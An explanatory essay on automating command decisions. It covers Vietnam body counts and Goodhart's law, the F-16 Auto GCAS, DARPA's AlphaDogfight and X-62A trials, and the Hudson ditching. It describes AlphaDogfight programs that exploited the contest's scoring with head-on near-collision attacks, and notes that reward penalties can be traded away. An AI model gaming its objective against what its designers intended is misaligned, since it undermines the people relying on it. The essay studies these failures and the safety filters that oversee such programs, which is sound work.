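# Automating command decisions: what performance measures show and what they leave out

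## What command is, and what a performance measure is

Automating command means giving a machine some or all of the decisions that a military commander or an aircraft captain would otherwise make. Software already does parts of this work. It flies mock dogfights against human pilots, pulls fighters out of dives before they crash, proposes targets and drafts battle plans. Testers can score performance on some of these tasks, and machines now score better than people on some of them.

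It is unclear whether a performance score is a reason to trust a machine with command. Commanders weigh conflicting aims and act on information they don't fully trust. Afterwards they have to answer for what happened, and nobody measures that. To judge a particular case, a reader needs some military doctrine, a basic understanding of optimisation, and care about what "responsible" means.

### Command and control

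The U.S. Army manual *ADP 6-0* (2019) defines command as the lawful authority that an officer holds over subordinates through rank or post. This authority belongs to an individual, never to a headquarters. Commanders answer for their own decisions and their subordinates' failures. They may delegate authority, but they keep the responsibility. If a captain sends a lieutenant to take a bridge, the lieutenant answers to the captain for how the platoon went about it, and the captain still answers to the colonel for whether the bridge is taken.

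Control means regulating forces so that the mission goes as the commander intended. Staffs do much of it, by gathering reports, passing on orders and adjusting the plan. The Army calls command more art than science and control more science than art, because control deals with things that staffs can analyse and measure, such as how fast a column moves or how much it consumes. Command includes working out whether and when to decide.

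Australian doctrine, as quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), divides command slightly differently. It separates what commanders have, which is responsibility, authority and accountability, from what they do, which is decide and lead. A machine can make some decisions, and testers can score how well it makes them. Whether it could have responsibility, authority or accountability is a different kind of question, which a high score on decisions doesn't help answer.

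Doctrine describes the job of command, but it records what an army wants from its officers, so it cannot settle what machines are able to do. The U.S. Army's denial that war is "a mechanical process that can be precisely controlled by machines" is a conviction. One part of the job is hard to score. Each commander writes a short statement, called the commander's intent, of the operation's purpose and how things should stand at the end. If the orders stop fitting the situation, the Army requires subordinates to depart from them to serve the intent. An evaluator who checked actions against the plan would mark down an officer who correctly departed from it.

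Civil aviation has a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. The U.S. rule *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must send the regulator a written report if asked. A separate rule for airlines, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), also puts the captain in command of the crew and makes the captain responsible for the safety of everyone and everything on board. Presumably the regulators expected that their rules would sometimes be wrong for the situation, and wanted someone on the flight deck who could recognize this, act on it, and be required to explain the decision afterward.

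### Objectives, data and limits

Optimising means searching the possible actions for the one that makes some quantity, called the objective, as large or as small as possible. An optimising system needs data or a simulator to estimate how each action would affect the objective. It also needs limits that rule out certain actions, however well they score.

People choose all of this, and the consequences of their choices are easy to miss. If the designers leave something out of both the objective and the limits, the system gives it no value. If the simulator contains a mistake, an action that looks excellent only because of that mistake will still rank first. Very often, nobody can measure the real aim, so the designers use a measurable stand-in, called a proxy.

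No computer is needed to see how a proxy parts from its aim. Daddis (2009), in *No Sure Victory*, a history of how the U.S. Army measured its progress in Vietnam, describes a contest called "Best of the Pack" that the 25th Infantry Division ran among its platoons. A platoon earned 10 points for each "possible body count", 100 for each captured enemy weapon of the kind that needs a crew, and 200 for each captured tactical radio. It lost 500 for each of its own soldiers killed in action. With *b* for bodies, *w* for weapons, *r* for radios and *d* for American dead, the score was

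*S* = 10*b* + 100*w* + 200*r* − 500*d*

The result was the platoon's "index of efficiency", and senior officers used it every month to pick out the "productive" units.

Three hypothetical platoons show how the formula works. The first spends a month around the same villages without being attacked, and the villagers begin to tell the soldiers where the mines are. It scores 0. The second fights a hard battle, loses one soldier and reports 60 enemy dead, so it scores 600 − 500 = 100. The third calls artillery onto a hamlet and reports 30 dead, half of them farmers. It gets the highest score, 300, and would still rank first with 150 if the farmers were excluded.

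Yet one of Washington's goals for 1966 was to raise the share of South Vietnam's people living in secure areas, and the first platoon did best by that standard. The formula has no term for civilians, so it gives their lives no weight. The platoons supplied the data themselves and had an interest in the result. The rules on whom soldiers could shoot were not part of the formula, which favoured the platoon that interpreted them most loosely.

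### The body count

The Army had a sensible reason to count bodies. Commanders in Normandy in 1944 could track their progress on a map, but Vietnam had no front line. General William Westmoreland, who led the American command there (MACV), meant to wear the enemy down by killing soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the southern insurgents could replace them. The point at which losses overtook replacements was called the "crossover point". Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, later wrote that they needed some idea of the enemy's losses to know whether they were reaching it. The Army therefore used the body count to measure attrition, which it treated as a proxy for winning.

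According to Daddis, MACV's rule was that a confirmed kill required an actual body, either of a man of fighting age or of anyone else known to have carried arms. Units were not to report probable kills, and it is unclear how the 25th Division reconciled this with awarding points for a "possible" body. The rule was weaker than it sounds, because a dead farmer of fighting age counted even if he had been unarmed.

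Officers then came under pressure from several sides to report high body counts. In October 1966 McNamara visited a division and showed displeasure that its count was lower than another unit's. Army officers generally held a field command for six or twelve months, too short for village security to show results, while a body count could rise in a week. Pentagon analysts pointed out that nobody suffered for overstating enemy losses, whereas a low figure could lead to questions about American casualties. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter of a Cambridge history of the Vietnam War, quotes Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. He recalled that callers on the radio would tell him to make a number up, and that he would eventually give them one, 250 for instance, to be rid of them.

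Lying was only part of the problem with body counts. Colonel Donald Siebert, a brigade commander whose superior did not press for high body counts, still began to doubt his brigade's tactics because its count was low. After a thorough review, he concluded that the brigade was providing local security as intended and that the enemy was avoiding the brigade.

*The War in Numbers* also describes a smaller case that involved no false reports. In 1964 American advisers began to judge the South Vietnamese coastal patrol by how many fishing boats it searched for weapons each month. The patrols responded by going where there were the most fishing boats, instead of where they were more likely to meet insurgents. The searches took place, and the count may well have been accurate. This example is more telling for automation because a machine has no career to protect and may never file a false report,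 but if its objective is the number of boats searched, it will also go where there are the most boats.

Economists and soldiers call this pattern Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, applies the usual wording to Vietnam: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A proxy tends to stop tracking its aim once people or programs optimize for it. Askonas adds that if MACV had somehow collected body counts in complete secrecy, they would have remained a valuable measure.

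There is still dispute over how badly the pressure distorted the figures. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam. Frank Jones, of the U.S. Army War College, reports that 64 percent completed it, and that 61 percent of those called the counts "often inflated". The best-known case is Speedy Express, an operation by the 9th Infantry Division in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969. By Askonas's figures, it produced 10,899 enemy dead and only 748 captured weapons, or about one weapon for every fifteen bodies. Critics alleged that many of the dead were civilians. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins*, Army officials attributed the low number of weapons to swampy ground, night fighting and the number of engagements that involved aircraft. Captured weapons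 are much harder to invent than bodies, but the ratio alone is not enough to establish which explanation is right.

Askonas, however, judges that MACV's overall estimates were wrong by no more than fifteen or twenty percent, because the largest share came from artillery and bombing, where assessment was stricter. *The War in Numbers* reaches a similar total, but its reasoning is hard to reconcile with Askonas's. It argues that soldiers could seldom inspect a bombed area, so a great many dead went uncounted, and these roughly offset the ones officers made up. Either way, the generals could also be right. A total that is about right because two large errors cancel is still no use for telling a good battalion from a bad one, which is what superiors were using it for.

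An accurate body count would not have saved the strategy. In Askonas's account, the Americans vastly underestimated the losses the enemy would accept and how far it could limit them by declining to fight. Daddis cites an Army report in which the enemy had started 88 percent of the engagements. Honest reporting would have stopped people from distorting the count, but the count would still have lacked half of what the crossover point required.

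The Army noticed some of this at the time. For its *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970), the U.S. Army War College questioned several hundred officers. They were well regarded, but the college acknowledged that they were not a random sample. The officers described inaccurate reporting as rampant and a typical commander as "engulfed in producing statistical results". The college proposed, among other remedies, removing statistical competition within units wherever possible.

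### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

When a machine takes over a decision, people can stay involved to different degrees. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the machine takes it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervisor stops it. With humans out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can approve or stop it. Hepworth and colleagues quote a related test that the U.S. Department of Defense uses for autonomous weapons, which is whether the system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. They also note that most writers treat autonomy as a spectrum, and real systems often fall between these labels.

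The labels describe who can approve or interrupt an action, not how much thought goes into it. An operator with ten seconds to approve the fiftieth target of a shift still counts as in the loop. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that the power to interrupt is the wrong focus, because commanders also exercise judgement beforehand, when they decide what kinds of target a system may attack and within what bounds. If the system stays inside those bounds, the commander has delegated the execution but remains responsible for the result. This seems right, provided the commander can foresee what the system will do. Filler accepts that condition, and holds that nobody may ethically or legally use a system whose behaviour they cannot reliably understand in the setting at hand.

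A person in the loop is also a weaker safeguard than it seems because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine does not flag. For example, a radar operator might confirm an airliner as hostile because the screen labels it so, or overlook a real attacker because no alarm sounded.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Filler describes a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when the ship, through negligence, collides with another. The navy relieves her of command. Whether she was responsible depends on which of four meanings of "responsible" we use.

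When we ask who was responsible for what happened to a ship, we may mean *cause*, and then the answer is probably the officer on watch, whose order put the ship where it was. If we mean *duty*, the answer is the captain, who had to see that the ship sailed safely even while she slept. Her duty included training the watch and deciding whom to trust with it. *Blame* depends on what each person knew and could have done, so a sailor at the wheel who carried out a reasonable order may deserve none, even though that sailor turned the ship. We may also mean who owes an *explanation*, and the captain owes the navy one even if she did everything properly.

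One word usually covers all these senses because they often occur together, but they can also occur separately. The American rule for pilots, for example, gives the captain the duty and requires an explanation if the regulator asks, but it does not presume blame.

A machine can cause a collision and keep a detailed record of what it did. Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which belongs to a human who must answer for the consequences. A good log helps an inquiry find that person but cannot replace them. Some philosophers think there will be harms for which no person can fairly be held responsible, a "responsibility gap", while Filler attributes any such gap to institutions that chose it or let it happen. The legal doctrine of command responsibility, under which commanders can be liable for crimes by subordinates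 that they should have prevented, developed around human subordinates and does not obviously fit either view.

The same four questions apply wherever a machine takes over part of a commander's work. What was measured? How did the machine and people each do on that measure? What did the measure leave out? Who answered for the outcome, and in which of these senses?

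## Fighter aircraft: preventing crashes and winning dogfights

Two American projects have let software fly an F-16 fighter, one in real jets and one in simulation. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), carried by hundreds of operational jets, takes over for a few seconds when a pilot is about to hit the ground. In the AlphaDogfight contest in August 2020, programs flew simulated F-16s against each other and then against a human pilot. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the contest to prepare for flying such programs in a real jet.

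The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) and dogfighting software have both produced impressive numbers, but the count of crashes prevented is much better evidence than the count of dogfights won. This is true even though the dogfighting software is far more sophisticated. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023).

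### How Auto GCAS works

A pilot can fly a working aircraft into the ground after becoming disoriented or passing out in a hard turn, which drains blood from the brain. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to crashes of this kind. Older systems only sound a warning, which cannot help an unconscious pilot.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit told him to pull up, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him to recover three times, the last time in a panic. At about the moment of the third call, the automatic ground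 collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Throughout the flight, the computer repeatedly uses the aircraft's position, speed and attitude to calculate the path the jet would follow if a recovery began at that instant. It compares that path with a stored map of ground heights, plus a safety buffer. The computer intervenes only if the path touches the buffer. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, and returns control to the pilot as soon as the jet will clear the terrain.

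A crash-prevention system needs to check whether the aircraft still has room to pull up. Checking whether its current path leads into the ground would be simpler, but a pilot diving at a practice target is on such a path for most of the dive. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car driving at a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. If the brakes slow the car at a constant rate *a*, a car at speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so it is safe only while the wall is farther away than that.

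For an aircraft that already has its wings level, a rough equivalent is the height it loses while pulling up:

*h* ≈ *V*²(1 − cos γ) / (*g*(*n* − 1))

Here *V* is the speed, γ the angle of the dive, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *n* the strength of the pull in multiples of *g*. At 400 knots in a 60-degree dive, a 5g pull uses up about 1,800 feet. (This assumes a constant speed and leaves out the time needed to roll, so a real system needs more room.)

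The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre. The designers could check a single fixed manoeuvre thoroughly in advance, and it needs less computing power than working out the best escape for each situation. Pilots also recognise it from their training. Hobbs and colleagues say this familiarity gave pilots a strongly positive view of the system.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

Auto GCAS is a collision avoidance system, but its engineers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering.

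"Do no harm" covers damage the system itself might cause. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery. The system must not act during aerial refuelling, when the jet is flying too slowly, or when a component it depends on has failed. Without that last rule, Hobbs and colleagues explain, a faulty navigation unit could make the computer roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. "Do not interfere" keeps the system from acting during landings. It also lets the pilot select a smaller safety buffer for low flying or switch the system off.

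The ranking makes sense given how pilots behave. During development, one pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, a recovery when there was no danger, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. A version that put preventing collisions first, and pulled up whenever in doubt, might therefore have prevented fewer collisions.

Ranking aims also differs from weighting them, because a gain on a lower-ranked aim can't make up for a loss on a higher one. The 25th Division's formula in Vietnam used weights, so 50 reported bodies cancelled out one dead American. Under the ranked requirements, no number of extra saves would justify a recovery in the middle of refuelling.

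The engineers still had to decide when an automatic recovery counts as interference. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The engineers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would scrape the ground, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so a system that waits until then does not overrule anything the pilot meant to do. In the 60-degree dive above, the jet descends nearly 900 feet in 1.5 seconds, so the computer would do nothing until the jet was within roughly 2,700 feet of the ground.

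### Saves and false alarms

According to Air Combat Command, testing of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system finished in the autumn of 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the system, and it had saved four pilots. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) gives a total of eight pilots and seven aircraft saved up to 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory gives a higher tally of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The system was earlier forecast to save nine pilots and 11 F-16s over the rest of the F-16's working life. The results have already reached or passed that forecast, unless the tally includes F-35s, which have had the system since 2019. In April 2026, Teichmann reported in *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* that the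 Air Force was still expanding and upgrading it.

Counting a "save" assumes that the jet would otherwise have crashed, which could be wrong. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese F-16V pilot who passed out in December 2025 and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. A wingman's radio calls woke the pilot, who recovered and landed safely. Taiwan's F-16Vs did not yet have Auto GCAS, because its makers had to adapt the system to the jets' older, analogue flight controls. But few of the American saves are likely to involve pilots who would have recovered anyway. Auto GCAS waits until an alert pilot would already have acted, and a pilot who has not acted by then has very little time left to wake up.

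Auto GCAS would not necessarily have prevented every crash of a jet that lacked it. Another Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026. A former test pilot told NOWnews that earlier installation might have prevented several of the fleet's crashes. But a former instructor warned against blaming the January crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system relies on data from the jet's mission computer and would not have worked if that computer had failed.

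The Air Force publicises the saves, but there seems to be no published count of false activations in service, even though the engineers ranked "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* still treats premature activations and false alarms as a problem that disrupts pilots and damages their trust. The saves are some indirect evidence that false activations are rare, since pilots would probably switch off a system that often interfered, and it cannot save them when it is off.

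Auto GCAS fits existing ideas about who is responsible. The pilot chooses the level of protection, can interrupt a recovery and remains responsible for flying safely. The system records every activation, so investigators can reconstruct what it did. If it ever flew a jet into the ground, questions about blame would go to the people who designed and approved it, as they would for a faulty aileron.

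### The rules of AlphaDogfight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program aimed to get pilots to trust software enough to leave the close fighting to it while they directed a group of drones. AlphaDogfight was meant to find out cheaply whether software could learn to dogfight at all. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the contest from the organisers' side in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Their laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, built the simulator and wrote practice opponents, and DARPA chose eight teams to compete.

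The finals took place on 18–20 August 2020. The teams fought the laboratory's programs on the first day and each other on the second. On the third day the best four met in knockout rounds of 20 fights each. Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin in the final by 16 kills to 4. Its program then fought five times against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who had graduated from the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course and wore a virtual-reality headset.

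The runners-up, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the exact rules. Nobody fired simulated bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone, 2 degrees wide, extending from its nose. At a distance of *d* feet the damage per second was

*D* = (3000 − *d*) / 2500

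This comes to 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it went below 1,000 feet, which represented the ground. If neither had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw. The programs could move the controls 50 times a second.

### What the programs learned to do

The strongest entries used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. The simulator based its reward on damage to the opponent. An untrained program almost never receives this reward because it rarely gets the opponent into that narrow cone. Lockheed's team therefore added smaller rewards for moves that pilots consider good, a technique called reward shaping.

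Lockheed's program had three separately trained sets of tactics and a selector that chose between them ten times a second. Slightly simplified, the selector's reward at each moment was

*R* = −θ/180 + 5*A* − 5*B* − 4*C*

θ is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and its opponent. *A* is close to 1 when the opponent is in its sights at a useful range, and *B* is close to 1 when it is in the opponent's sights. *C* rises from 0 to 1 as the aircraft sinks through about 1,300 feet, to keep it away from the 1,000-foot floor.

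This formula does not depend on how close the two aircraft pass. One of the three sets of tactics had a penalty for getting too close, but only when chasing from behind, to stop the aircraft from overshooting. The other two sets learned to attack from all sides, including head on.

Heron's program won its fights in a similar way. The Center for Public Integrity reported that it turned towards its opponent at once, flew straight at it with the gun firing, and swerved away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Air Force and Navy training rules normally forbid pilots to come within 500 feet of each other or to attack head on, partly to prevent accidents and partly because, in war, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly through the wreckage and suck metal into the engine. Under the rules that Pope and colleagues describe, the simulator did not include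 wreckage.

DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping tends to encourage behaviour that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game". Here, though, the contest's own scoring mattered more than the shaping. It gave full credit for a head-on kill, so even a program trained on damage alone would have had an incentive to attempt one. This is the pattern Goodhart's law describes, and it involved no dishonesty.

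The head-on attack was not obviously a mistake. The training rule exists largely to protect pilots, and an uncrewed aircraft has none on board. The Center for Public Integrity quotes Peter Singer, of the think tank New America, suggesting that AI-flown aircraft could absorb enemy fire to shield human pilots. A commander might well accept a one-in-five chance of losing a cheap drone to wreckage in exchange for a certain kill, but refuse the same odds for a crewed jet. Either choice is defensible, but somebody has to make it, and in the contest nobody did because the scoring did not count wreckage.

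### What the 5–0 result shows

Heron's program beat Banger 5–0, and Banger never fired a shot. He lasted longer only in the fifth fight, when he used aggressive evasive turns. Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0.

If the five fights were independent, winning all of them would still be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true winning rate of only 55 percent. The pilot's lopsided losses and Lockheed's matching result are better evidence than the score, and they show that the programs were clearly better than these pilots at this game.

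But the game removed much of what makes air combat hard. Each program received its opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, without sensor noise. Aviation Today (2020) notes that this never happens in real combat, and DeMay and colleagues list "perfect state information" among the contest's unrealistic features. The organisers tried to be fair by displaying matching information in the pilot's headset, but a person reading gauges cannot correct the aim 50 times a second. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated for DARPA, spoke of "superhuman aiming ability" in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). If aiming was the decisive advantage, it is probably also the one that noisy sensors would reduce most.

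Pope and colleagues found another weakness when they moved a trained program to a different type of graphics processor. Identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. These differences accumulated over thousands of control movements, and the program lost some fights it should have won. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places. Real sensors and air would introduce far larger differences, which rounding cannot remove.

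People at DARPA drew different conclusions, and the evidence supports Mock's. David Honey, the acting deputy director, said when he opened the contest that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. Mock said that the trials did not show definitively what an AI pilot could do, and that the AI worked "in this limited area, in this specific scenario".

### Rules of conduct on the X-62A

To find out which simulator results would hold up in real flight, DARPA and the Air Force used the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Programs from the ACE project first flew it in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Pilots stay on board and are responsible for safety.

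DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA's *ACE program achieves world first for AI in aerospace* (2024) calls this the first time AI had flown a fighter against a piloted one at dogfighting range.

Those totals show how much work it took to get from the simulator to the air and how quickly the engineers could revise the software, but they don't measure performance. A reader judging whether the programs behaved acceptably would want to know how often they broke a safety or conduct rule and how often a pilot on board had to take over.

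With a real opponent, a near-collision could kill people. One way to teach a program not to come too close is to add a penalty to its reward, as Lockheed had done for the altitude floor. But a program can still incur the penalty if doing so earns a larger reward. In Lockheed's formula, an aircraft at 1,100 feet loses 4 points for being low but gains 5 if it has the opponent perfectly in its sights. In practice the penalty worked quite well. Earlier versions of the program lost up to 5% of their fights against a given opponent by dropping below the floor, and the version that Lockheed entered in the finals lost none that way in 300 test fights. These results don't guarantee that the program will stay above the floor in situations it has never met.

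The alternative is to keep the rule out of the reward and enforce it separately, which Hobbs and colleagues call run time assurance. Auto GCAS is an example, with a human pilot in place of the program. When the program proposes a movement of the controls, a separate and much simpler piece of software checks whether the aircraft would still be able to obey the rule afterward. If so, the movement goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the software substitutes a safe movement, which in some designs is the one closest to what the program proposed.

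For example, a rule that two aircraft at the same height must stay 30 metres apart is

√((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)²) − 30 ≥ 0

where (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂) are their positions in metres. As with the car and the wall, it is not enough to check this when the aircraft are already close. Two fighters flying head on at 400 knots each approach one another at about 1,350 feet per second, so they cover the last 500 feet in less than four tenths of a second. The software has to start turning the aircraft well before that.

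Engineers can verify a small filter of this kind much more easily than a large neural network, and they don't have to verify it again whenever the network changes. Air Force Research Laboratory officials credit the X-62A's safety system with letting them fly a program, revise it and fly the new version within hours. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a filter flown on the same aircraft. In April 2026 the Air Force Test Pilot School tested improved safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its operators, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

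Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee these filters give holds only as far as the model of the aircraft is accurate, and that a filter should add to confidence in the main program, not replace it. A filter also needs to know where the other aircraft is, which the simulator provided. And it can enforce only rules that engineers have written in terms of things the aircraft can measure. Rules about distance and altitude are easy to write this way, but for a rule such as "stop if the other pilot is no longer a threat", someone first has to decide which measurements show that.

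### What has flown since

In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while AI flew it at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a piloted jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). Flights since then have gone beyond dogfighting. The Aviationist (2026) describes tests of a Lockheed program for evading missiles, in which engineers corrected the code and reloaded it within hours.

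The tests most relevant to AlphaDogfight's weaknesses took place in April 2026. The X-62A carried a pod that finds other aircraft by their heat, and the AI used live data from the pod to fly into position against a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. This is progress, because the programs in the 2020 contest never needed a sensor. But the total of 27 doesn't give a success rate without the number of attempts, and an intercept is easier than a fight against an opponent who is trying to shoot back.

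The Air Force is now adding more aircraft through VENOM, a project that converts ordinary F-16s so that AI can fly them. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reported in July 2026 that flights had started. According to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), the organisers had planned to pick three X-62A research projects for the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and received more than 30 proposals.

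### Why a crash count is better evidence than a dogfight score

Flying into the ground is almost always bad, and nobody disputes whether it has happened, so the designers of Auto GCAS could count the crashes they wanted to prevent instead of using a proxy. The main drawback that a count of saves leaves out is the unwanted recovery. The engineers made avoiding these a higher priority than saves, and measured when pilots would object. With a reliable figure for false activations, the score would cover nearly the whole aim. Auto GCAS leaves every other decision to the pilot, so its record does not need to show that it would be good at anything else.

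Shooting down another aircraft is sometimes the aim of a mission, but it can also distract from that aim. A pilot escorting bombers who chases an enemy fighter for five minutes may shoot it down but lose the bombers. Pope and colleagues similarly describe dogfighting as groundwork that pilots must master before they move on to escorting aircraft, defending a location or suppressing air defences. DeMay and colleagues say the goal is for AI to work alongside human pilots, not replace them.

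The pilot or a commander also has to decide whether the other aircraft is hostile, whether to fight it, and when to break off. AlphaDogfight's organisers settled all of this before each fight began. Each side faced one known enemy and had nothing to protect and no reason to leave, so the 5–0 score is no evidence of how well the program would make these decisions. Better sensors and safety filters can make up for the trial's perfect information and lack of a 500-foot rule, but they do not give the program a reason to fight or to stop.

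## Two airliner emergencies: the Hudson landing and the Boeing 737 MAX

The AlphaDogfight programs always had exact information about what they were fighting and where it was, but an airline crew in an emergency has to work out what has gone wrong before it can do much about it. After US Airways Flight 1549 came down on the Hudson River in January 2009, investigators had to judge whether the captain should have flown to a runway instead. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, investigators had to explain why the pilots had not reacted as the manufacturer expected. Both inquiries depended on how long a crew needs to recognise a failure and decide what to do.

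### 212 seconds

Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 carrying 155 people, left LaGuardia Airport in New York for Charlotte on 15 January 2009. About two minutes later, at some 2,800 feet, it hit a flock of Canada geese. Each engine took in at least two birds of about eight pounds each, and the plane lost almost all its thrust within seconds. The times below come from the cockpit recording in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

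| Seconds after the birds hit | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 | The captain notices both engines losing speed |
| 10 | He starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that drives a generator |
| 12 | He takes over the flying from the first officer |
| 17 | He asks for the checklist for losing both engines |
| 22 | He reports the emergency and says he is turning back towards LaGuardia |
| 59 | Offered a LaGuardia runway, he declines and says they may end up in the Hudson |
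| 99 | He asks about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey |
| 120 | He tells the passengers to brace for impact |
| 134 | He tells the controller that they can't reach Teterboro |
| 212 | The aircraft touches down on the river |

The captain flew, talked to the controller and looked for somewhere to land while the first officer worked through the checklist. This division of labour matters for proposals to leave one pilot alone in cruise. The checklist suited the emergency poorly because Airbus had written it for a failure above 20,000 feet, and the crew got through only about a third of its three pages. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that could not be restarted.

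Before the Hudson landing, the captain started the auxiliary power unit early, a step that was not in the part of the checklist the crew reached. The NTSB calls this step critical because it kept the aircraft supplied with electricity and its flight-control protections working. An examiner who scored the crew on following the checklist in order would have given him no credit for it.

### Could they have reached a runway?

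The captain told investigators that turning back to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice". If he had found halfway that he could not make it, he would have had nowhere else to land. Before committing to a runway, he needed to be sure he could reach it without overshooting, line up with it, stay on it, and touch down gently enough not to collapse the landing gear and start a fire. He judged Teterboro too far away for an aircraft so low and slow, while the river was long, wide and smooth.

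In April 2009 the investigators tested these options in a simulator at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse. They matched the conditions of the flight as closely as they could, and pilots tried to reach an airport, starting just before the engines failed. After discarding five runs for bad data or malfunctions, they had 15 left.

| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
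| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

In all eight successful runs, the pilot turned towards the airport immediately. The investigators also made one run with a 35-second delay, to allow time for recognising the loss of thrust and deciding what to do. In that run, the pilot tried to land on LaGuardia's runway 13, which had the best record, and failed.

One failed run is thin evidence, but some rough arithmetic supports it. According to the checklist, an A320 gliding at its best speed covers about 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet of height, so from 2,800 feet it could glide about 7 miles. LaGuardia was about 4.5 miles behind it, which leaves 2.5 miles to spare. But an aircraft flying away from the airport uses up its margin twice, once on the way out and again on the way back. If *R* is the gliding range, *D* the distance to the runway and *v* the speed, the longest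 delay that still allows a return is

*t* = (*R* − *D*) / (2*v*)

At 200 knots this comes to a little over 20 seconds, well short of a 35-second delay, and the turn itself would use up more height. The calculation leaves out the aircraft's spare speed at the moment of the strike and the little thrust it had left, which would help somewhat.

### Judging a decision with hindsight

Pilots succeeded in eight of fifteen simulator attempts, but this rate does not measure the chance that the captain of Flight 1549 gave up, because the NTSB had fully briefed the simulator pilots before they flew. They knew that the engines would fail, and when, and they had already decided where to go. The captain had to work all this out as it happened, and some of what he saw was misleading. At 74 seconds, for example, he remarked that the left engine was recovering a little.

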